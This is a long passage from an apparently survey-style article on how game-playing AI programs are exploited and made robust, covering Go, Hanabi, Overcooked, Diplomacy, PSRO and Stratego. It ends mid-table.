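The sponsors reportedly hope to hold a match every year. Morse says that next time they may turn on handicap mode and let KataGo calculate during its opponent's turns. If they make both changes and Shin loses, the result won't show which one mattered. KataGo is free to download, so professionals could test the effect of each setting by playing many games under each combination.

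### Why Shin's wins do not test the known attacks

Morse says that the known attacks on KataGo were "not at all part" of Shin's wins. He thinks Shin could have tried one, but that it "would have been lame" because anyone could do it. He also says that the obvious attacks no longer work, but the match provides no evidence about that because Shin did not try them.

Shin had a strong financial incentive to win. According to 观察者网, he received a luxury car and 250 million won, which included his appearance fee. But he also cared about how he played. According to Morse, he wanted to show the fans something better after losing the first game. A professional may refuse to use a method that looks like a trick, even with a large prize at stake.

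Morse believes many other exploitable weaknesses remain. In commentaries on his own games, Shin has sometimes called KataGo's recommended move an error. Such errors may be too small, or too hard to bring about, to decide a match.

### What people find and what they miss

People can find a weakness without a computer's help when its effects are easy to see. MaNa saw AlphaStar chasing the raids, and the poker professionals who beat Claudico noticed that it had trouble with unusual bets. People are less likely to find a long plan that looks bad until the end, such as the cyclic attack, which they learned only from a trained adversary.

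Morse points out that the cyclic attack became famous partly because people could easily understand it. Other weaknesses may involve patterns that mean nothing to a human player. Human opponents would miss most of these, however many games they played.

A win rate also depends on which strategies the opponents try. Suppose a plan always beats a program, but only one team in 1,000 would think of it. In an event as large as OpenAI Five's, about three teams would use the plan. If each played twice, the plan would cause about six losses in more than 7,000 games. The program would still win over 99% of its games, even though anyone who knew the plan could beat it every time.

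Organisers could search for coverage gaps by keeping one version of the program fixed, publishing its games and letting people play it as often as they liked. ROA-Star's series against three professionals came close to this. Organisers could also offer a prize for any winning method that others can repeat, which would give players a reason to use tactics they would otherwise find dull or embarrassing.

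## Cooperative games and partners who do not share the convention

A cooperative program can fail with the first unfamiliar partner it plays with, even when that partner is trying to help. By contrast, few of the people who played against competitive programs in public matches found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

### Why a shared goal changes the problem

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small games to explain the difference between competition and cooperation. In the competitive game, a program picks the option that guarantees it 3 points. Its opponent then makes a mistake, and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the program picks an option that gives both players 8 points if its partner replies well. The partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst possible result.

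Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, playing an equilibrium strategy in a cooperative game does not protect an agent against a partner who follows a different convention. Partners who have learned different equilibria can fail together even if they make no mistakes.

In Hu and colleagues' lever game with nine 1-point levers and one worth 0.9, suppose two strangers each choose the odd lever with probability p and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. Their expected score is

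0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

This is highest at p = 1, where they score 0.9 every time, compared with an average of 0.11 at p = 0.

Practising with partners committed to each of the ten levers would not solve this game. The program would learn the right reply to each partner, but it would have to choose a lever before it could identify which one it was facing. If the two played a second round, it could copy the lever its partner had just chosen. Practice with many conventions therefore helps only if the program can find out during the game which one its partner follows.

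### Other-Play and Hanabi

Hu and colleagues designed a training method, Other-Play, that finds choices like the odd lever. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of swapping labels that change nothing about the rules or rewards, such as exchanging two of the 1-point levers. During training, the program plays with a copy of itself whose labels a random symmetry has shuffled. It tries to maximise

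E_φ [J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the pair's expected score, φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the shuffle φ, and E_φ is the average over all the symmetries. If the program settles on lever three, its shuffled partner pulls lever three only one time in nine, so the private agreement stops paying. No symmetry moves the odd lever, so an agreement to use that one survives.

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. The players score up to 25 points together by playing cards in the right order, and three wrong cards end the game. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Players often agree that a hint has a further meaning, such as "play your newest card". The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them.

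The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network. They compared each agent's score when paired with a copy of itself to its score in cross-play with the other 11.

| Training method | With its own copy | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
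| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The plain self-play agents played almost perfectly with copies of themselves but were almost useless when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read the hint as "play your second card".

The prediction task raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play did, although it dealt with symmetries only indirectly. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on what a hint literally reveals. Other-Play also still allowed some arbitrary conventions. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works even when the colours are shuffled.

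Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so a good cross-play score did not guarantee good play with people.

Other-Play also needs someone to list the game's symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoid symmetries by training a series of agents, each to be a good partner for the one before. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues made it competitive with Other-Play by training all the agents at the same time. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi,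 Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) give agents something in common to coordinate on by encouraging both partners to attend to the same prominent objects in a scene.

### How much cross-play can measure

Ideally, separate teams would each write their own version of a training method and then pair their agents. Researchers usually run one version with several random seeds instead. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this shortcut is misleading. The researchers built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative card game, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded half the versions because these played poorly even with their own copies. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

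The shortcut therefore seems fair for Other-Play in this game, but all these agents still learned by the same basic method. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) found that partners with a different background are a much harder test in Hanabi. Agents trained by self-play with a strong incentive to keep their choices varied scored 24.48 with their own copies and 24.43 with agents trained from other random seeds. They scored 11.64 with bots that had learned from human games, and only 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. The separate runs had evidently reached compatible conventions that differed from the human ones.

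### Overcooked with human partners

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version with five kitchens. They trained some agents only with other agents, and others with a model that imitated people. They had about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and used half of the data to build this model and the other half to build a separate simulated human for tests.

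Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. They did better than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two.

In a kitchen with two pots, a self-play agent used only one and waited for its partner to collect the soup while the person was filling the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with the simulated human, perhaps because people learned to work around them.

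The human model behaved less predictably than a self-play partner, so it may have helped agents by exposing them to more situations rather than by resembling a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many kitchens.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence for the rival explanation. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play agents from different random starts and saves each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained, which gives 96 fixed partners. A new agent then learns to work with all of them. In a study with 114 people, those paired with this agent delivered significantly more soups than those paired with agents trained by self-play, in a population or with a human model.

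Training with unskilled partners made a large difference. The agent and a simulated human delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained solely with fully trained partners. Using four self-play agents, each saved at all three stages, gave 8.4, and using 128 gave 10.8. Training with 12 partners of varied skill therefore worked better than training with 32 experts with different habits. One likely reason is that people often stand still, which expert agents rarely do. This suggests that the agents mostly lacked experience with ordinary human slowness rather than with different conventions.

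The study's human model learned from only half of 25 recorded games, and a better model might have trained a better agent, so the study doesn't show that human data is useless. Fictitious Co-Play also has a weakness, because all its partners learn to pursue the official reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup takes far fewer moves than tomato soup. None of the trained partners makes tomato soup, so the agent spoils the plan of a person who prefers tomatoes.

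People do not all share one convention either. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) examined situations where different conventions call for different moves, and found that the self-play convention worked well in only half of the situations that arose in play with people.

### New kitchens and new partners

Jha and colleagues later ran much the same test that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained a self-play agent across many generated kitchens, and it worked well with people it had never played with, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). This makes sense if private conventions tend to depend on details of one kitchen, such as a particular counter or pot.

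Training in varied surroundings does not completely prevent agents from forming conventions that new partners don't share. Zhang and colleagues used a simple game in which two players score by going to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play on many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method.

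That method uses many kitchens throughout training. It trains a population of self-play agents, saves them at several stages, and then trains a new agent with all of them. The new agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which requires anticipating its partner's actions. In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, it scored higher than five other agents, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained specifically for them.

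Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores, and Jha and colleagues had got poor results when they trained standard networks on both varied partners and varied kitchens. More experience was therefore not enough, because the network also had to be able to learn from it.

### Programs written by language models

Since then, large language models have overtaken these methods on some of the hardest cooperative tests. Chirra and colleagues gave each model up to two hours to write a game-playing program, test it by pairing it with a copy of itself, and revise it. They told the models to write programs that would cooperate well with independently written partners. The language models did not take part in the games themselves.

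The table shows average scores in one OvercookedV2 kitchen where partners have to establish a convention as they play. Players lose points for wrong deliveries, so scores can be negative.

| Method | With its own copy | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 194 | −30 |
| Other-Play | 175 | −11 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 95 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 231 | 218 |

Fictitious Co-Play, which had succeeded in the original Overcooked, did badly in several of these kitchens even when paired with a copy of itself.

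The language models were trained on a vast amount of human writing, and their programs may work together because the models share that background, much as two people from the same town might choose the same meeting place. But the models had not simply memorised the answers. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens in the benchmark, yet its programs beat every earlier method in cross-play. The models' programs also worked together in two new kitchens that the researchers designed.

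The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked for programs that would score as high as possible with copies of themselves, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. So these models could create private agreements very well, but largely did not when the task required avoiding them.

In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues could test directly whether a missing convention was the cause. Many human players agree beforehand on a published set of conventions, and the bot Will-Hanabi follows the basic level of that set. The researchers gave some of the language models a written description of these conventions. The table compares the results with those of Off-Belief Learning, an earlier method that limits how much hidden meaning agents read into each other's moves. A game counts as zero if the players lose all their lives, so the scoring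 is stricter than in Hu and colleagues' test with people.

| Agent | With its own copy | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

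A written description of the conventions raised Fable's score with Will-Hanabi from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The model and the game were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that Fable had scored lower because it didn't know the convention. The description made no clear difference to Fable's scores with the bots trained on human games.

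For the last row, the researchers trained a neural network by self-play while also rewarding it for matching the moves of a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from the conventions. This network did better than any other agent when paired with either kind of bot. The partners in all these games were programs, so the results still need testing with people.

### Diplomacy, where partners are also rivals

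Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and try to control more than half of its 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. In the no-press version the players can't talk, so they have to rely on shared expectations about who will attack where.

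In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version, where nobody has an ally, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%. However, an exploiter trained against DORA won about 90% of their games.

The seven-player results depended on who the other players were. If all seven players are equally good, each scores 14.3% on average. One DORA agent scored 11.0%, slightly below that average, against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games. One SearchBot scored just 1.1% against six DORAs. Even when two DORAs came from separate training runs, each scored only between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other.

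In a follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a program called Diplodocus to stay close to human play. They first trained a network to imitate people. During self-play, each player then maximised

u(π) − λ D(π‖τ),

where u(π) is the expected score of policy π, τ is the imitation of human play, D measures how far π has moved away from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

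The best policy under this rule plays each action with a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer move's expected score is 0.1 higher. The policy chooses the rarer move about 23% of the time with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01. Diplodocus modeled other players as having a range of values for λ, but used a very low value for its own moves after the first turn. It could therefore predict that its partners would play like people without keeping its own moves as close to human play.

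The researchers then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one program and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Each program played only 50 games, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large.

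Starting from human play was not enough to produce this result. One program started from human play but had no penalty for leaving it, and drifted away from it during training. In games among a mixed group of programs, it scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28–29% for Diplodocus. Many of the other programs in the group had learned from human games, so the test favours human-like play, but a program also needs to play that way when its partners are people.

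### What human data costs

AlphaStar's designers used a similar penalty mainly to help their agents explore a huge game. In cooperative games, human data also shows which of many workable conventions the partners will follow, and no amount of self-play can reveal this.

A program penalized for departing from human play is unlikely to find good strategies that people never use. If the penalty is strong, the program may rarely choose a move that people almost never make, even if that move would score more. A weak penalty lets the program choose such a move, but only if its search includes it. Diplodocus examines at most 30 likely actions per player on each turn, out of an enormous number of possible actions.

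In Hanabi, human influence seems to lower an agent's score with its own copy only slightly if that influence is loose. Will-Hanabi, which follows its conventions strictly, scored 21.05 with its own copy, over three points less than the best self-play agents. The network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program scored 24.28 with its own copy, almost as much as those agents, and was also the best partner for Will-Hanabi.

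Training from human play has a different drawback in Diplomacy, where it can leave a program well prepared for some unfamiliar players and poorly prepared for others. A program that Bakhtin and colleagues had trained this way in earlier work scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a program that will work with people, provided the recorded games resemble the way those people play.

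Relying too literally on an imitation of people can also hurt performance. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program to be the best response to their imitation of human play. It scored 18% in the mixed group, well below Diplodocus, which was trained on the assumption that other players would be similar to people but less likely to blunder than the imitation.

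## Diversity, varied starting positions and adaptation as remedies

Records of human games prepare a program for the way people play, but contain few of the strategies people avoid. Retraining on a known attack helps only after someone has found the attack. Tseng and colleagues concluded from their Go experiments that defences did not generalise and that training lacked diversity. Researchers have tried to supply that diversity in advance by growing a population of opponents, starting games from unusual positions, and stopping the program from settling on too few moves. They have also let the program adjust to each opponent during play.

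### Growing a population by best responses

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is the double oracle algorithm with trained networks in place of exact best responses. It works as follows:

1. Each player starts with a small population of policies, often just one.
2. The policies play one another, and their average results fill a payoff table.
3. The algorithm treats the choice of policy as a small game and computes an equilibrium of it, which gives each policy a probability.
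4. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy against an opponent that picks one of the existing policies with those probabilities at the start of each game.
5. The new policy joins the population, and the process repeats from step 2.

The result is a mixture of policies, and most of the computing time goes to training and testing them. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) timed their version on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. Training new policies took 60% of the time, filling the payoff table took 31%, and computing the equilibrium took less than 1%.

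A population's exploitability is the exploitability of the best mixture that anyone can make from its policies:

PE(Π) = min over mixtures σ of the policies in Π of exploitability(σ).

Adding a policy can never raise this number, because the best mixture can give the new policy zero probability. But a badly chosen policy may not lower it either. Progress can be slow when the algorithm chooses its training mixture from the payoff table alone, because the table contains no information about untried strategies. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for any such rule, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy. With 100 strategies, that can take 99 rounds, even in a game where a rule with access to all the payoffs would need at most three.

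The researchers' own method, Global PSRO, trains several candidates against different mixtures of the population. It then estimates how exploitable the population would be with each candidate added, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. The researchers compared methods on Goofspiel, a card game in which players make secret bids for prizes, and gave each method the same amount of play. In the 13-card version, the final population's estimated exploitability was 0.046 with Global PSRO and 0.193 with standard PSRO. In Kuhn poker, a very small game, standard PSRO did about as well or slightly better.

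### Different behaviour and new weaknesses

Many versions of PSRO reward a new policy for differing from the existing ones by training it to maximise its expected score plus a weighted measure of that difference. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) describes several such measures, and *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) divides them into two kinds. Behavioural diversity means that policies reach different positions or choose different moves there. Response diversity means that they get different results against the current opponents. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) uses a bonus that widens the range of results the population can produce.

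A policy can behave differently without testing an opponent in any new way. For instance, a Go player who has already won can fill in the last neutral points in many different orders. Yao and colleagues show that differences in results, which seem more useful than differences in behavior, can also mislead.

In the paper's example, one player has ordinary rock, paper and scissors. The other also has a strong version of each, which beats the ordinary version instead of tying with it. The first three rows of the table show the second player's population, and the last two show candidates to join it. So far, the first player's population contains only rock, paper and an even mix of the two.

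| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half strong rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Strong scissors gets the same results as ordinary scissors against every current opponent, so it earns no bonus for response diversity. The half-and-half candidate earns a bonus because no mixture of the existing policies would produce its results.

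Yet strong scissors is the useful addition. The existing population can guarantee an average of 0.2 points per round by playing scissors 40% of the time, strong rock 40% and strong paper 20%. Adding strong scissors raises that guarantee to a third of a point, the best possible in the full game. Adding the half-and-half candidate doesn't raise it, because strong rock does at least as well against every strategy.

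The bonus misses strong scissors because strong and ordinary scissors differ only against an opponent who plays scissors, and nobody in the opponent's population does. A reward for response diversity therefore has the same coverage gap as the population it uses. Rewarding new behaviour wouldn't reliably solve the problem, since the half-and-half candidate is also new in that it sometimes plays ordinary rock, which no existing policy does.

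Yao and colleagues instead compare each new policy with every possible mixture of the old ones and reward its distance from the nearest mixture. They proved that if this process can no longer find a policy outside those mixtures, the population contains an equilibrium. In Leduc, final exploitability was 0.590 without the bonus. A moderate bonus (λ = 0.5) reduced it to 0.356, but a large one (λ = 5) raised it to 0.664. Exploitability allows for every possible opponent, so it is a stricter test than a match against other trained agents. Calculating the bonus took about 8% of the computing time.

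The bonus helped less consistently in the larger game, 13-card Goofspiel, where Zhang and colleagues tested it with four rules for choosing the training mixture. After 19 million steps, the populations trained with the bonus were more exploitable under all four rules. After 154 million steps, the bonus had lowered estimated exploitability under three rules, most clearly from 0.230 to 0.149 when PSRO trained against an even mix of its policies. Under the fourth, which used the equilibrium mixture, the estimate was 0.193 without the bonus and 0.211 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

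### Adding more opponents

A simpler approach is to train against more opponents and rely on chance to make them different. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) alternated between training one main agent and training a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting settings. They then froze the main agent and trained new attackers against it.

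One of the two games was Laser Tag, in which agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. The victims trained for 25 million steps. Attackers overtook victims trained by self-play after fewer than 15 million steps on average, but needed almost twice as long against victims trained with 80 opponents. Times for victims trained with 20, 40 or 60 opponents mostly fell in between, though the results were noisy.

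Every opponent trained for as many steps as the main agent, so a population of 80 multiplied the total training by 81. That is a lot of extra training to double the attacker's work, and attackers that kept training eventually beat these victims on average. The attackers' average score against the self-play victims fell after about 20 million steps, apparently because the attackers' training became unstable. Some self-play victims were also hard to beat from the start, so luck in a single training run can matter as much as the method.

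In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. The researchers found no successful attack until they added a channel that let the players send each other one of 50 signals. The signals had no effect on the game, and a perfect player would have ignored them, but they gave the attacker a way to confuse its victim. Training with just two opponents removed most of this weakness, and training with 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear further benefit.

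Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents a program needs to train against depends on how many broadly different strategies the game has. If so, two opponents might be enough for a game with only a few such strategies, while 80 might be far too few for Go. Their attackers were likely to find strategies similar to those of the training opponents because both learned by the same method. An attacker that used a different method might have needed less time.

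### Held-out programs in Core War

Human-written opponents that a program never faced in training are a more independent test. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, players write short programs that try to crash each other in the shared memory of a simulated computer. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write such programs and revise them over many generations.

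One study began by evolving a separate program to beat each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human programs, 96.3% could be beaten or tied by at least one evolved program. But a typical evolved program could beat or tie only 27.9% of the human programs, so most had specialised in their own training opponent.

The researchers then ran the process in rounds. Each new program had to do well against the winners of earlier rounds, much as AlphaStar's agents trained against frozen past players. In 96 separate runs, the programs beat or tied a growing share of human-written programs they had not seen in training as the rounds went on. One of the best programs beat or tied 84.5% of them. Training against up to ten previous winners produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than training against only the latest one.

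This is good evidence that a growing set of opponents improves results against outsiders. But the people who wrote the human-written programs had not seen the evolved ones. Even the evolved program that scored 84.5% loses to about one in six of the human-written programs, and an opponent who knew which ones beat it could choose one of those.

Programs from separate runs also increasingly won and lost against the same opponents, even though their code remained different. If independent runs tend towards the same behaviour, combining more of them will add less variety than one would expect from their number. However, the tendency was weak and showed only in averages over many runs.

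Variety of behaviour did help the search itself. A mediocre program with unusual behaviour can be a useful starting point for a strong one. In each round, the method kept the best program for each combination of two features: how many processes it started and how much memory it used. When the researchers kept only the single best program, later rounds produced weaker programs.

### Changing where games start

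Opponents used in training can also encounter unfamiliar situations if their games start there. Wu picked such positions for KataGo by hand, which requires knowing which situations are unfamiliar. A program can instead start from positions saved from its own past games, but these include only positions it has already reached.

Regret can guide the choice of starting positions automatically. It is the gap between the result a program gets from a position and the best result it could have got. A large gap suggests that the program has something to learn there, whereas regret is zero if the position is lost whatever the program does.

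*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, a method that applies this idea to the map and the opponent together. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a list of maps on which the learning agent had high regret. Choosing the opponent and the map separately can miss the agent's worst failure. For example, regret against opponent A might be 0.5 on both of two maps, while regret against opponent B is 0.9 on the first map and zero on the second. Opponent A and the first map have the higher averages, so separate choices would select A on the first map, even though the agent does worse against B there.

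MAESTRO generated harder environments as training went on, with denser walls in Laser Tag and more sharp bends in a racing game. The tests used Formula 1 tracks and human-designed mazes that the agents had not seen in training. They therefore measure how well agents handle unfamiliar environments more than how well they handle opponents who play in unfamiliar ways.

MADRID, from the same thesis, uses regret to examine a finished program, TiZero, which is a strong agent for a football video game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is, and for each area it stores the starting position from which TiZero falls furthest short of a reference policy. To find these positions, it repeatedly makes small changes to a stored position, lets both TiZero and the reference policy play from there, and keeps the new position if TiZero's shortfall is larger. The stored positions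 show TiZero's weaknesses across the whole pitch, including one that involves the offside rule.

MADRID can find a mistake only where some reference policy does better. If TiZero scores on 10% of attempts from a position and the reference scores on 40%, the estimated regret is 0.3. If both score on 10%, the estimate is zero, even if a good player would score every time. MADRID will therefore miss weaknesses that come from habits TiZero shares with the reference policies. It also only locates failures, and TiZero would still have to train on them.

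In a related 2023 experiment, Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind trained a team of AlphaZero chess players with a reward for playing differently from one another. Together, the players solved twice as many hard puzzles as AlphaZero. The puzzles included Penrose positions, artificial set-ups that people can recognise as draws but that chess engines tend to misjudge. Choosing the most suitable player for each opening also gained about 50 rating points over AlphaZero.

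The puzzle result shows that programs trained in different ways have different blind spots. But a puzzle counts as solved if any member of the team finds the answer, while in a real game the team has to decide which member to trust. The puzzles were also fixed in advance, whereas an attacker could look for positions that defeat the whole team.

### Regularised self-play in Stratego

Besides growing a population, one way to deal with cycles in self-play is to change how a single program learns. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that keeps moving towards whatever beats its opponent's current play goes from rock to paper to scissors and back. A penalty for straying too far from an even mixture of the three moves can reduce these swings until the learner settles near equilibrium.

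One such method is magnetic mirror descent. At each step it chooses the policy π that maximises

E[q(a)] − α D(π‖ρ) − (1/η) D(π‖π_now),

where q(a) is the expected score of action a, D measures how far apart two policies are, and π_now is the current policy. The α term pulls the policy towards a reference ρ, and the last term limits how much it can change in one step. Diplodocus used a similar pull towards human play in Diplomacy. Here the reference is usually a player that chooses at random.

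The pull also affects coverage by keeping unpopular moves in use. If the learner settles with q unchanged and a uniform reference, it plays each action with probability proportional to exp(q(a)/α). With α at 0.1, a move that looks 0.3 points worse than the best one still occurs 5% as often. But five such moves in a row would occur about once for every three million times the five best moves did. The penalty therefore keeps single odd moves in the training games but rarely produces long plans that look bad until the end.

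DeepMind used a method from this family for DeepNash, its 2022 program for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey of self-play that DeepNash ranked third on the Gravon website and won nearly every match against other programs.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain why DeepNash's ranking was a weak test. Most strong players had already left the site, which listed only 25 players in its final ranking for 2022. DeepNash's opponents also did not know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of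 the highest-ranked players it faced.

Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which learned Stratego entirely by self-play. They pulled it towards random play, strongly at first and less as training went on. When they reduced this pull too quickly, the program's choices lost their variety, and it often became easy to exploit.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. The match met most of the conditions for exposing a coverage gap, because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to study it between games, and earned $100 for every win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

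Players noticed that Ataraxos often put its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and used some bluffs that people think are far too risky. Self-play had led it to break human conventions. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash at 2025 prices, and took about a thirtieth as many games.

Another self-play program did similarly well in Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that the program trained for seven days on four graphics processors and then ranked first in all ten weekly tables during two months on the public server. Its records against the two strongest human players were 189–67 and 32–18. The first player had 256 games to find a reliable way to beat it but won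 only about a quarter of them.

These results are strong evidence against weaknesses an expert can find by playing, but weaker evidence against those exploited by long plans like the cyclic attack in Go.

Exploitability can be calculated exactly in smaller games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) does this for five, including versions of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million decision points. Across 7,000 training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning methods with a suitable incentive to play randomly produced the least exploitable players overall. DeepNash's method sometimes matched them but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, though it found an equilibrium in some runs of one game.

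So self-play does not always need a population to become hard to exploit. But the comparison used only the original version of PSRO, without a diversity bonus or the improvements in Global PSRO. Every run also stopped after 10 million steps, when all the methods still seemed to be improving.

### Adapting to the opponent

With the remedies so far, the program stops changing once training ends. A program can also model its opponent during play and adapt its strategy, as the poker program AlphaExploitem did.

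Even a program that does not adapt needs some model of its opponent. Before each move, Ataraxos guesses the opponent's hidden pieces and plays out possible continuations, assuming that the opponent plays as it does. Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part of this search contributes.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search that guesses hidden pieces as if the opponent moved at random | 2,148 |
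| Full search | 2,218 |
| Full search, free to move far from the trained policy | 1,733 |

The last version performed far worse than the program with no search. It chose moves that worked well against the habits of its own network but failed against other opponents. A detailed model of an opponent can therefore be worse than none if the program relies on it too heavily and the real opponent plays differently.

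A deceptive opponent can create such an error on purpose. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors at random for 20 rounds and then always plays whatever beats its opponent's most common choice so far. The opponent plays rock for the first 20 rounds and breaks even on average. The program then switches to paper, and the opponent switches to scissors. Rock remains the opponent's most common choice for the next 20 rounds, so the program keeps playing paper and loses all of them.

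The program can limit the damage by following its model with probability p and otherwise playing at random. On average, it then wins p points per round from someone who always plays rock and loses at most p points per round to someone who has fooled it. In poker, though, pretending to be weak often means making plays that lose chips even to an equilibrium strategy. A program can then risk what it has already gained from those mistakes and still do no worse overall than an equilibrium player would expect to.

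Adaptation also takes time. A poker program plays many hands in a session, but a cyclic attack in Go happens once per game, and KataGo usually detects it only when the ring of stones is already lost. A program could still learn between games, as Libratus did when its designers repaired its strategy overnight, but it would have to lose to a new attack before it could prepare for it.

### Comparing the remedies

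Regularised self-play has the best results against skilled people who knew they could look for a weakness, and it takes little compute. PSRO variants have strong results by the stricter standard of exploitability, but in much smaller games. The table compares these remedies with league exploiters, retraining on known attacks and re-solving during play.

| Remedy | Notable result | Main cost or limit | Tested on outside opponents? |
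|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | Estimated exploitability of 0.046 in Goofspiel, against 0.193 for standard PSRO | Training and comparing many policies | Yes, trained attackers in benchmark games |
| Diversity bonus | Exploitability in Leduc fell from 0.590 to 0.356 | About 8% of computing time, and a bonus that is too large does harm | Yes, every possible opponent in a small game |
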